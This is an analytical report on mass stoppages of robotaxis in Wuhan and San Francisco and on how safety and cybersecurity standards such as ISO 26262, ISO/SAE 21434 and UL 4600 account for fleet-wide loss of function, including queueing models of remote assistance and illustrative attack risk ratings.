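Large numbers of driverless taxis stopped in traffic in San Francisco in December 2025, in the Chinese city of Wuhan in March 2026 and in San Francisco again in July 2026. Nobody has shown that any of these stoppages was an attack. A power cut set off the first, police attributed the second to a system failure, and a holiday traffic jam set off the third. The stoppages are still useful evidence, because an attacker who cut the same data link or overloaded the same remote staff would leave passengers and other drivers in much the same position.

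An earlier, smaller stoppage occurred in June 2022, when several driverless cars belonging to Cruise, then Waymo's main rival in San Francisco, stopped together at a junction and blocked it until employees came to move them. By September 2023, the city's fire department had logged about 50 incidents that year in which driverless cars obstructed emergency crews or fire stations (Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin, *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo To Turn Over Safety Data*, 2023).

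### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

The Chinese internet company Baidu runs its largest driverless taxi service in Wuhan, under the name Apollo Go. Police there began to receive calls at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March that its cars were blocking roads (Caixin Global, 2026). A traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026). A Chinese commentary, 数智研究社's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), says 80 to 100 cars stopped on main roads, including two of the city's ring roads. Some stood on overpasses and elevated roads, with passengers inside for up to two hours (Gioino, 2026).

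金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) describes one passenger's ride in a car that set off jerkily, turned a corner and stopped. The screen displayed instructions to stay belted in and a notice that staff would arrive within five minutes. After ten minutes nobody had come, so the passenger pressed the SOS button and within seconds reached an operator, who blamed a network failure and offered a refund. The door opened normally and the passenger walked away. According to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026), another passenger was cut off every time they pressed the button, then rang customer service more than 20 times before anyone answered.

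Being able to open the door helps passengers less on an elevated road. According to Reuters, the traffic officer said that some passengers hesitated to get out. Financial News (2026) adds that many thought it too dangerous with so many vehicles moving around them.

In a briefing early the next morning, police said that everyone had got out safely and nobody was hurt. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) notes that videos online showed other vehicles running into the back of stopped cars, and 数智研究社 also reports several rear-end collisions. Both accounts can be true, since many such collisions injure nobody. None of these reports gives the number of collisions or the speeds, so it is unclear from them how close the outage came to causing a serious accident.

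The cause is even less certain. Police suspected a system failure and kept investigating. 数智研究社 states as fact, without naming a source, that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, which triggered a policy of stopping where they were. According to 金融科技日报, Baidu had not published the cause or details of any repair by 5 September.

A lost link would explain why so many cars in different places stopped on the same evening, and it fits what the operator told the passenger. But an SOS call got through from at least one stopped car, so a fault in Baidu's servers or software seems more likely than one in the mobile network, unless SOS calls travel by a separate route. The other calls may have failed because the link was broken or because there were too few operators. An intruder on the servers could also have caused all of this, though nobody has reported any sign of one.

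If the lost connection was the cause, the cars' sensors, brakes and computers were probably still working, and the cars stopped because they were designed to. That was a poor design choice for a ring road if the cars could still sense the road ahead. A draft Chinese standard finished in June 2026 would require automated systems to handle communication failures without outside help.

Baidu suspended its entire Wuhan service the next day. Officials from two national ministries then met eight companies that build or run self-driving cars, according to ArenaEV's *Why China just put the brakes on new electric robotaxis*. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that by late April, China had stopped issuing new robotaxi licences and barred companies from adding cars to their fleets. A fault at one company thus held back its competitors. On 23 July, San Vicente's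 *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported that permits were available again.

The Wuhan cars returned in early August without publicity, according mainly to customers' posts that Chinese news sites repeated. 凤凰网科技 listed three districts, all away from the busiest central streets, where people could order a car again. In one of them, Caidian, users waited a long time without any car accepting their order.

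### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

On a Saturday before Christmas, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many of its traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns in order of arrival. Sometimes, though, a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it may go, and waits at the junction for the answer. Waymo introduced these confirmations when its fleet was small. Its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog.

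According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses passenger services, signals began to fail around noon, but the cars had little trouble for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company started calling some of them back because its premises had also lost power. Requests rose well above their usual level at about 5 p.m., and at 5:55 p.m. Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

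Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in which the car could not proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Several reports gave the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a hearing summary by SFCTA, the county's transport authority, both mention more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, nearly twice the number of cars in the area.

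Waymo points out that the count includes stops with ordinary causes, such as a congested merge, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. The count also does not measure how long each stop lasted, so a car that waited two minutes counts the same as one that blocked a junction for an hour.

The city's records fill part of that gap. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transport, delaying one vehicle by 41 minutes. An ambulance blocked by a stalled car reached its call 40 minutes late. Another stalled car blocked a fire crew heading for a burning building, and firefighters at the substation fire had to move a third to make room for the next crews.

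During the blackout, emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. In an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response, and Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

The filings are the parties' own accounts, not a regulator's findings. Waymo and the city want the commission to set different rules, and each chose what to include. The city admits that it cannot always separate delays caused by the cars from those caused by the blackout, but it also believes that its staff were too busy to record every incident. The timed events, such as the ambulance delay, are its strongest evidence.

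The cars' behaviour also raises a question about their level of automation. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith has argued that a system belongs at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely while it waits for help, or reaches a minimal risk condition. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he considers Level 3 arguably more accurate for a system that just pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not.

### San Francisco, 4 July 2026

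Crowds gathered near the Golden Gate Bridge for the Independence Day fireworks, and the bridge was closed to traffic. Dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in the jam, and some ran out of power and waited for a tow truck, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026). KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State* (2026) reports that more than 30 filled the only parking area for the show and blocked it for hours. Others stopped in traffic lanes, trapping the city's shuttle buses.

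The San Francisco traffic jam probably began before the Waymo cars' batteries died, although BGR's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* describes the dead batteries as its cause. Waymo blames extreme congestion, and the mayor wrote to the state that the cars were already struggling with traffic and pedestrians before the fireworks began. Cars that then ran out of charge would have prolonged the jam.

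A driverless car cannot save energy in a jam by switching off its sensors and computers. Suppose that these and the air conditioning draw 3 kilowatts. A car that enters the jam with 9 kWh, a tenth of a 90 kWh battery, is empty after

9 / 3 = 3 hours

A half-charged car would last 15 hours, so the cars at risk are those due for charging. An operator can reduce the risk by sending only well-charged cars to such an event. Anyone able to hold a fleet in a jam for an evening could drain the batteries of the cars with the least charge without tampering with a charging port or a control unit.

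Many people in the area also lost mobile phone service. The robotics researcher Phil Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a car stays stuck if it needs help and has no connection. It is unclear whether this happened on 4 July, because Waymo mentioned only the traffic in its statement.

### The three stoppages compared

| | Wuhan, March 2026 | San Francisco, December 2025 | San Francisco, July 2026 |
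|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Suspected system failure | Power cut that darkened traffic signals | Holiday traffic jam |
| What the cars depended on | Probably the link to the back end | Confirmation from remote staff | Battery charge, perhaps the mobile network |
| Cars | About 100 | 829 in the area, 1,593 stops | Dozens |
| Duration | Up to 2 hours for passengers | At least 2 minutes per stop, far longer for some | Hours |
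| Recovery | Police and company staff at the scene | Over 96% of stops ended with the car driving on, staff fetched about 60 cars | Some cars towed |
| Known harm | Blocked main roads, reported rear-end collisions, no reported injuries | Late ambulance, two fire responses obstructed, blocked public transport | Blocked streets and parking, trapped shuttle buses |

Far more cars were involved in December than in Wuhan, but most could leave as soon as somebody responded to them. The cars in Wuhan stopped in more dangerous places, some of them in fast-moving traffic.

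### Remote assistance as a queue

The December backlog follows from the arithmetic of queues. Suppose that requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ a minute and that the remote staff together can clear μ a minute. If the team is treated as one very fast worker, the average time until a car has its answer is

1 / (μ − λ)

provided that λ is smaller than μ. A team that can clear 20 requests a minute answers in 6 seconds on average when 10 arrive each minute. At 19 a minute the average is one minute, and at 19.8 it is five. From 20 upwards the wait has no stable value and keeps growing for as long as the overload lasts. An operator watching the average wait gets little warning, because it stays short until the team is almost fully occupied.

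Suppose next that requests jump to 30 a minute at 5 p.m. The backlog grows by 10 a minute, so by 5:55 p.m., when Waymo suspended its service, 550 cars would be waiting. A new request would then take

550 / 20 = 27.5 minutes

The queue takes time to clear even after the service is suspended. If new requests fall to 5 a minute, the backlog shrinks by 15 a minute and takes another 37 minutes to disappear. These rates are invented, but the delay matches the city's records, in which reports of stuck cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m.

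In a real fleet the queue is limited, because a car that is already waiting sends no more requests. With 829 cars and 20 answers a minute, the wait cannot exceed about 41 minutes, and it gets that long only when every car in the fleet is standing still.

Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country, according to KQED's report on a city hearing in March 2026, but SFCTA's summary of the same hearing says the company declined to give the ratio. If the figure of 70 is right and also applied in December, a simple shortage of operators may not explain the backlog. The 7,000 crossings over 11 hours average fewer than 11 a minute. Even if every crossing had needed a confirmation, 70 operators could have spent more than six minutes on each and still kept up.

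The peak must have been well above that average, and operators also had to look after cars in other cities. But the gap is wide enough to take seriously a suspicion Smith raised before Waymo published its explanation. Smith had seen operators elsewhere in the industry with poor systems for sorting, assigning and reassigning requests, and warned that such systems could cause longer delays than a lack of staff alone.

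The order in which requests are answered matters because stopped cars block one another. Pictures from December show robotaxis stuck behind other robotaxis. If ten cars stand in a line and the front car's request is last in the queue, answering the other nine first frees none of them. Smith suggests that this is hard to fix in a system that treats each car as independent. A better system would first free any car blocking an ambulance, then find the car at the front of the line and free it before the others.

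Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the confirmations they need. In the example above, halving the requests from 30 to 15 a minute would stop the queue from growing endlessly and bring the average wait to 12 seconds. Doubling the staff instead would bring it to 6 seconds, but only if the extra people were already at their desks.

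Fewer requests also help against an attacker, who could overload the queue by creating situations that confuse many cars, or by disrupting the network or the computers that remote staff use. If the disruption reduces μ to zero, adding staff doesn't help. A car that can decide for itself keeps moving, but nobody checks its decision at a junction where it is unsure. The new setting that marks a region as blacked out changes the behaviour of many cars at once, so Waymo has to protect it like any other fleet-wide command. Falsely marking a region should do little damage as long as each car still obeys a traffic light that it can see working.

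### Getting stranded cars off the road

When a Waymo car blocks a fire engine, the crew first tries to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they use the car's external microphone and loudspeaker to ask a remote worker to move it. If the worker can't, the company can release the controls so a firefighter can drive it away. Each step delays the emergency response, and the last two depend on someone at the company answering.

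A Waymo spokesperson told KQED that the company's roadside staff and tow trucks retrieved 62 cars in December and that first responders moved two more. City records, however, mention at least four incidents in which first responders moved cars. Waymo's figure includes cars that had parked out of the way, so not all were blocking traffic.

Retrieval is slow because somebody has to travel to each car. Suppose a company has ten crews, and each needs 45 minutes to reach a car and move it. Fetching 64 cars takes seven rounds, or just over five hours. If none of the 829 cars had been able to drive on, the same crews would have needed 83 rounds, or 62 hours of continuous work. The December evening was manageable largely because most of the cars could drive on once they received an answer. An attack that also prevented them from restarting, for instance by corrupting their software, would leave more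 than ten times as many cars to retrieve. Crews would also have to drive through the jam the cars had caused.

San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, has asked the state to make operators prove that they can quickly clear disabled cars from traffic lanes, EVwire reports. Hiring enough crews for the worst day would be expensive, since nearly all of them would be idle the rest of the time. Operators could instead share tow trucks or train local garages, but if a disaster stopped several fleets, they would all need help at once. Operators could also stop sending out cars sooner after traffic signals fail. In December, five hours passed between the first dark signals and the surge in requests, and an operator that had withdrawn cars during that time would have had fewer to rescue.

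### How many stopped cars freeze a city

In *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (2019), the physicists Skanda Vivek, David Yanni, Peter Yunker and Jesse Silverberg calculated what would happen if hackers stopped internet-connected cars at random in Manhattan. They used percolation theory, the mathematics of how scattered pieces join into a connected whole. They counted a street as blocked when stopped cars formed a barrier across all its lanes, then removed the blocked streets from the map and checked whether drivers could still cross the city.

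The street network splits into disconnected areas at about 13 stopped cars per kilometre of lane, according to Physics Magazine's *When Cyberattacks Bring Traffic to a Halt*. That is about 30% of the cars on the road at midday. Because more cars are on the road at rush hour, 20% is enough then, according to Georgia Tech's *Hackers Could Use Connected Cars to Gridlock Whole Cities* (2019). Half that share would seriously hinder emergency vehicles.

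A simplified version shows why the number of lanes matters so much. If a stopped car takes up 7.5 metres, a kilometre of lane holds 133 of them, and 13 fill about a tenth of the spaces. A block 75 metres long has ten spaces in each lane. Counting only barriers of cars standing exactly side by side, the chance that a street with n lanes is blocked is

1 − (1 − 0.1^n)^10

This gives a 65% chance of blockage for a one-lane road, 10% for two lanes and 1% for three. The true chances are higher, because a staggered row of stopped cars can also block the road. Narrow streets become blocked first, and the wider avenues keep the city connected until many more cars have stopped.

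The researchers call their estimate conservative. They looked only at whether streets were open or closed, and left out the traffic that spills from a closed street into its neighbours. They also assumed that the hackers would not choose where the cars stopped. *Cascading dynamic slowdowns around hacked vehicles*, a later conference abstract by Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, included the spillover and found that even a small share of stopped cars causes significant gridlock if they stay stopped long enough. Manhattan's grid offers many alternative routes, so a city with fewer of them could become gridlocked sooner.

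None of the real stoppages came near these thresholds across a whole city. Apollo Go serves 3,000 square kilometres of Wuhan, so 100 stopped cars are one for every 30 square kilometres. They would reach the critical density only if they all stopped within less than 8 kilometres of lane, or about 2 kilometres of a four-lane road. If all 829 Waymo cars had stopped at once, they would have reached it on 64 kilometres of lane, far less than there is in a third of San Francisco. The harm was local, and much of it came from single cars. One car held up the ambulance, an effect that a model of a whole city's connections does not capture.

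To freeze a city's traffic, hackers would have to attack ordinary connected cars as well as robotaxis. If 40% of the cars on the road were connected, they would have to stop half of those to reach 20% of the traffic. Physics Magazine quotes Silverberg as calling the midday share a tall order. The hackers would also have to stop the cars while they were moving. A command that only blocks the starter, like the one in the Texas case, would leave most cars in garages and parking spaces, where they would not block traffic.

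As a defence, the researchers propose dividing the cars among separate networks, so that an intruder cannot reach all of them through one, and keeping cars that could be hacked together away from each other. In the simplified model, if the cars are split into ten well-mixed groups and an attack on one group succeeds, stopped cars fill a hundredth of the spaces instead of a tenth. The chance that a two-lane block closes then falls from 10% to 0.1%. The benefit disappears if the ten groups run the same faulty software or depend on the same mobile network.

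## How safety engineering accounts for a deliberate loss of function

An automated car can lose its camera image because a connector breaks, the sun is low or someone points a laser at the camera. Engineers prepare for the broken connector under ISO 26262, the low sun under ISO 21448 and the laser under ISO/SAE 21434. A fourth standard, UL 4600, covers the overall argument that a driverless vehicle is safe. All four are voluntary, although regulations such as UN Regulation No. 155 require carmakers to manage some of the same risks.

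### Malfunctions, limitations and attacks

ISO 26262 is the main standard for functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in a car's electrical and electronic systems. It covers only injury to people. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) points out that the standard excludes damage to property, even to the car itself.

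*Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) explains that availability becomes a safety requirement when nobody is constantly supervising a driving system, because the system must stay available after a failure to prevent a hazardous situation. Its power supply must also stay available, but developers of on-board supplies have analysed only voltage stability and energy balance, according to a University of Stuttgart project sheet.

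The guidelines in the current, second edition of ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2018), include a chapter on safety-related availability. It covers the driving situations in which a function must stay available, ways to prevent a hazardous event after a fault, and how the car may operate afterwards. The guidelines explain the rest of the standard but add no requirements. ISO is preparing a third edition, and opened a 12-week ballot on the draft guidelines, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 10* (2026), on 14 October 2026. The draft still covers only hazards caused by malfunctions. UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) put publication of the third edition in 2027 at the earliest.

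ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the specification has a gap, or a sensor or program performs too poorly for the situation. Its first edition dates from 2022, and a second was at the working-draft stage by July 2026. According to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026), the draft includes communication with a back office that can affect a vehicle's decisions. It would therefore cover cars that stop in traffic because they lose their link to the back office, which is one suggested explanation for the Wuhan stoppage. The draft excludes cybersecurity threats and "deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use".

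These boundaries leave some deliberate acts that no standard clearly covers. Activists in San Francisco who put traffic cones on robotaxi bonnets caused no malfunction and did not tamper with any software or data. ISO 21448 would probably cover a cone blown there by the wind but arguably not one placed by an activist, although the car needs to respond to both in the same way.

ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), covers attacks and lists availability, along with confidentiality and integrity, as a property that can be worth protecting. The standard deals with one item at a time, meaning the components that together perform a function such as braking, and does not cover back-end servers. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025) expected work on a second edition to start in 2026 and take at least three years, and listed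 external systems among the things it would still leave out.

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that operate without human supervision. It is built around the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is safe for a particular use and environment. The third edition added self-driving lorries, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). According to *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026), ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are insufficient for Levels 3 to 5, and UL 4600 and the newer ISO 5083 are ways to close the gap.

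### How engineers rate a malfunction

The hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) in ISO 26262 rates each combination of a malfunction and a driving situation on three scales.

| Level | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Practically never occurs | Generally controllable |
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare | At least 99% of people avoid harm |
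| 2 | Severe injuries, survival likely | Under 1% of driving time | 90% to 99% avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening or fatal injuries | 1% to 10% of driving time | Under 90% avoid harm |
| 4 | – | Over 10% of driving time | – |

The three ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), from A to D. If none is zero, their sum gives the same level as the standard's table: 7 means A, 8 means B, 9 means C and 10 means D. A lower total requires only ordinary quality management. Level D has the strictest rules for design and testing, and a target of fewer than 10⁻⁸ dangerous random hardware failures per hour, compared with 10⁻⁷ for level B.

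In HARA, exposure is the likelihood of being in a given situation, such as driving on a motorway. HARA does not rate how likely the malfunction is, so engineers then have to make it rare enough for the safety integrity level that HARA assigns.

### How engineers rate an attack

In the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434, engineers first list the assets an attacker could damage, such as the messages that control the brakes, and work out who would be harmed if an asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. They rate that harm as negligible, moderate, major or severe in four categories: safety, financial, operational and privacy. Then they trace the ways an attacker could cause it, rate the feasibility of each, and combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5. Finally, they decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

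The standard leaves companies free to choose how they rate feasibility. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, set out its three example methods. The most detailed gives points for the time an attack takes, the expertise, inside knowledge and equipment it requires, and how hard it is to get access. A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low and 25 or more very low. The example risk matrix, part of which *Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) reproduces, then gives the risk value:

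| Impact | Very low feasibility | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Major | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Negligible | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

### Three immobilised cars compared

The ratings below cover three attacks. In the first, someone drains a parked car's battery overnight by sending commands from a hijacked app account. In the second, a remote intruder cuts the drive power of a Level 2 car on a motorway. In the third, a lidar jammer beside a motorway makes a driverless car stop in its lane. The ratings are illustrative, and another team could reasonably choose different ones.

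| | Parked car, drained | Level 2 car, drive power lost | Driverless car, stopped in lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | S0 | S3 | S3 |
| Exposure | E4 | E4 | E4 |
| Controllability | C0 | C1 | C3 |
| **HARA result** | **No ASIL** | **ASIL B** | **ASIL D** |
| Safety impact | Negligible | Severe | Severe |
| Financial impact | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Operational impact | Severe | Severe | Severe |
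| Privacy impact | Negligible | Negligible | Negligible |
| Attack feasibility | High | Low | Medium |
| **Safety risk** | **1** | **3** | **4** |
| **Operational risk** | **5** | **3** | **4** |

The feasibility ratings come from these points:

| | Parked car, drained | Level 2 car, drive power lost | Driverless car, stopped in lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to 1 month, 4 | Up to 6 months, 17 | Up to 1 month, 4 |
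| Expertise | Proficient, 3 | Expert, 6 | Expert, 6 |
| Inside knowledge | Public, 0 | Public, 0 | Public, 0 |
| Access | Easy, 1 | Easy, 1 | Easy, 1 |
| Equipment | Standard, 0 | Standard, 0 | Custom-built, 7 |
| **Total** | **8** | **24** | **18** |

Hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) sets no safety requirements for a car whose battery has been drained. A car that will not start injures nobody in the situations engineers normally consider, so severity is rated zero, and the ratings for exposure and controllability then make no difference. The measurements by Cho and colleagues on real parked cars would not change the severity rating, however quickly the battery went flat.

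TARA classes the same event as an operational loss. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) gives a worked example in which a failed headlight has a major operational impact, because the driver has to take the car to a mechanic. A car that cannot be driven is a greater operational loss, so a rating of severe is reasonable.

A single overall rating would hide the differences between the three cars. *A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), for example, takes the highest rating in any category as the overall impact. Under that rule, all three attacks rate as severe, and the drained car ranks first because it is the easiest to attack. That order is wrong for preventing deaths, so a company that uses TARA to protect people needs to keep the safety risk as a separate figure.

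### When nobody can take the wheel

The Level 2 car and the driverless car have the same severity and exposure ratings, so the difference between ASIL B and ASIL D comes entirely from controllability. When the Level 2 car loses drive, it coasts for several hundred metres, and the driver can usually steer it to the hard shoulder. That justifies C1 if the driver is paying attention. If enough drivers rely on the assistance system and look away, C2 is more realistic, and the result rises to ASIL C.

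Passengers in the driverless car have no controls, and a remote operator may have no connection. The rating also counts what other people can do to avoid harm, such as braking or changing lane in a car behind, so these limits do not by themselves make the rating C3. A driver who comes round a motorway bend at 110 km/h may have no time to do either, so C3 is appropriate there.

The rating is less clear-cut on city streets because it depends on how quickly drivers react. In simulations by Brettin, Braun and colleagues, the collision share was 8% to 9% for a one-second reaction and half or more for a two-second reaction. If these shares applied to drivers in general, they would mean C2 and C3 respectively. At S2 and E4, that would give ASIL B for prompt drivers and ASIL C for slow ones. The safety level of a driverless car thus depends partly on assumptions about how other drivers react, although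 they have never agreed to act as its back-up.

Some of this is lost when engineers pass their ratings to the security team. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023), a TARA has to derive its safety rating from ISO 26262. If it uses only the severity, as in the table, the Level 2 car and the driverless car get the same safety impact rating, although only the Level 2 car has a driver who can steer.

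An attacker also undermines the exposure rating. If a driverless car spends 0.5% of its time in tunnels without a shoulder, exposure there is E2, and a dangerous stop that nobody can avert rates as 3 + 2 + 3 = 8, or ASIL B. A random fault would rarely occur in a tunnel, but an attacker can wait for the car to enter one. If exposure were rated E4 instead, the same stop would be ASIL D.

### Why failure rates do not carry over to attacks

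Engineers often protect an essential function with two channels, for example two brake controllers, either of which can stop the car. If each fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour and the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is about

10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰

That is a hundred times better than the ASIL D target. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables both channels, such as water in a shared connector, the probability is about

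0.01 × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁷

which is a thousand times higher and misses the target by a factor of ten. A third channel with the same connector would not help. It would reduce the independent part to 10⁻¹⁵ and leave the 10⁻⁷ unchanged. To meet the target, engineers would have to bring the shared share down to 0.1%.

ISO 26262 deals with this problem for accidental failures. Part 9 (ISO, 2018) contains a procedure for analysing dependent failures and a framework for finding them. Engineers look for anything the channels share, such as a power supply, clock, location or supplier.

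Failure rates no longer help when the problem is a software flaw. If both brake controllers run the same flawed program, an attacker who can exploit the flaw in both will disable both with a probability close to 1. The figure of 10⁻⁵ describes how often parts fail by chance, not how often somebody will attack. Chip maker Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* describes failures from such built-in flaws as "not mathematically predictable" and says that simple redundancy cannot prevent them.

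ISO 26262 handles built-in flaws through careful development and testing, which also leaves attackers fewer to find. But a high safety level does not guarantee security. Lockstep processors run the same calculation on two cores and compare the results to detect a chance error in one of them. Breier and Hou cite research in which lockstep processors certified to ASIL D were susceptible to deliberately induced faults.

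The arithmetic is just as misleading after the first failure. If one of the two channels stops working and the car takes ten minutes to reach an exit, the chance that the other fails by accident on the way is

10⁻⁵ × 10 / 60 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁶

Driving to the exit is then clearly better than stopping on the motorway. But if an attacker caused the first failure, the second could follow within seconds.

### A fleet that shares one back end

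The same calculation is more extreme for a fleet. If 1,000 robotaxis each have a disabling failure at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, independently, the probability that all of them stop in the same hour is

(10⁻⁵)^1,000 = 10⁻⁵'⁰⁰⁰

which is zero for any practical purpose. If 1% of those failures come from a back end that stops every car at once, it is 10⁻⁷, or about once in 1,100 years of operation. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes a very reliable server. A back end that stopped the fleet once a year would have a rate of about 10⁻⁴ per hour.

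A second server protects against a burnt-out power supply, but not against an intruder if both servers have the same default password, like the one Shah and Curry found at two carmakers. Separate cars can also be affected by a single attack if they rely on the same company. McManus (2026), in *Hackers podem tomar o controle do seu carro com um ataque cibernético?*, reports that hackers attacked the computer systems of Delta, a Russian maker of car alarms, in January 2026, and that some owners said they could not unlock or start their cars with the app.

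HARA and TARA are poorly suited to this kind of loss. HARA rates one vehicle in one situation. TARA rates harm to road users from one item at a time, so an engineer could give a thousand stopped cars the same severe rating as one. Breier and Hou point out that ISO/SAE 21434 allows companies to add impact categories, and an operator could add one for the number of vehicles a single act can stop. But the servers would still be outside that standard's scope, so somebody would have to assess them under a different one.

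### Analysing safety and security together

Some engineers want to replace the separate analyses with a joint one. The best-known method is STPA-Sec, a security version of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control. Analysts draw the system as controllers that give commands, then ask whether it would be dangerous for each command to be missing, given at the wrong time, given when not needed, or cut short. They look for causes only after this step, and in STPA-Sec these include deliberate ones.

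The command to stop in the lane is dangerous if the car fails to give it after losing all its sensors, and also if the car gives it in a tunnel with all its sensors working. A broken sensor, a software error and a jammer can all cause the unnecessary stop, so the analysts consider them together. A team that looked only at malfunctions might treat the stop as the solution and never ask who could trigger it. The method also does not require probabilities.

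A joint analysis produces long lists but doesn't show which entry matters most. It also requires people who understand both fields, and it must be updated whenever there are new findings in either one. A new attack can be published in any week, while the approved safety documents for a brake system may stay the same for years.

Engineers can get guidance on how safety and security affect each other without doing a full joint analysis. BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems*, a British code of practice on the impact of security on safety, also covers roadside equipment, repair facilities and digital services, which the vehicle standards mostly leave out. A revised edition came out on 7 April 2026, according to en-standard.eu's *Connected Automotive Ecosystems* (2026).

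### Separate analyses with a hand-over

Most of the standards assume that safety and security teams work separately and exchange results. ISO/SAE 21434 requires companies to maintain communication channels between cybersecurity and related disciplines such as functional safety. Teams can use these channels to share information about hazards and threats and to settle conflicting requirements. For instance, a safety engineer may want a faulty control unit to disconnect itself, while a security engineer worries that an attacker will trigger the disconnection.

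Separate safety and security teams fit the way carmakers and their suppliers are organised, and each team can use specialists and methods that auditors already know. The weakness is in the information they exchange. A severity rating is easy to pass on, but the security team also needs the assumptions behind the safety design, especially which components the safety team has treated as independent. For the two brake controllers, the security team should receive the claim that no single cause disables both, then look for a shared program, update key or diagnostic command that would disprove it. The claim should go back to the safety team whenever a software update changes whether it holds.

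This seems the most practical starting point for existing companies. It works only if someone has the authority to reopen a finished safety analysis, because otherwise the security team's discovery won't be included in it.

### Back-ups that differ

Neither kind of analysis removes a shared flaw. Diverse redundancy, such as a back-up computer that runs different software, should force the attacker to find a second flaw.

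The feasibility points show how much that can help. Suppose that an expert with standard equipment and easy access needs three weeks to find a flaw in one computer. The attack scores 4 points for time, 6 for expertise and 1 for access, a total of 11, which means high feasibility. If the other computer takes another three weeks, the time category moves from "up to one month" to "up to six months", the total rises to 24 and feasibility falls to low. Much of that improvement comes from the scale, which adds 13 points at the one-month boundary even though the attacker's work has only doubled.

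Diversity is expensive, and anything the two computers still share can cancel its benefit. If both accept updates signed with the same key, an attacker who steals that key can compromise both without finding a flaw in either. An attacker who can send a back-end command that both obey doesn't need a flaw either. Proving that two programs are different enough is also hard, since separate teams may misread the same specification in the same way. Diversity therefore makes most sense for the few functions that bring the car to a stop, with the two computers sharing as little as possible.

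### Safety cases that change with experience

A safety case can bring these analyses together. In a presentation of UL 4600's third edition, Phil Koopman described its approach as goal-based. The standard requires the developer to show how the vehicle achieves each goal, without prescribing a design. In Koopman's example, reported by UL Standards & Engagement, the goal is to avoid pedestrians, and a developer might argue that the car will steer round those it detects and stop if it cannot steer round them.

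An operator could argue in the same way that its cars remain safe when they lose a function. Its main claim might be that a stop in a traffic lane does not create an unreasonable risk. That would rest on narrower claims: such stops are rare, other drivers can see the stopped car in time, the operator removes it quickly, and no single cause stops many cars at once. Each needs its own evidence, such as failure records, traffic simulations or recovery times. A reviewer could then see that a test with one stranded car does not support the claim about many cars.

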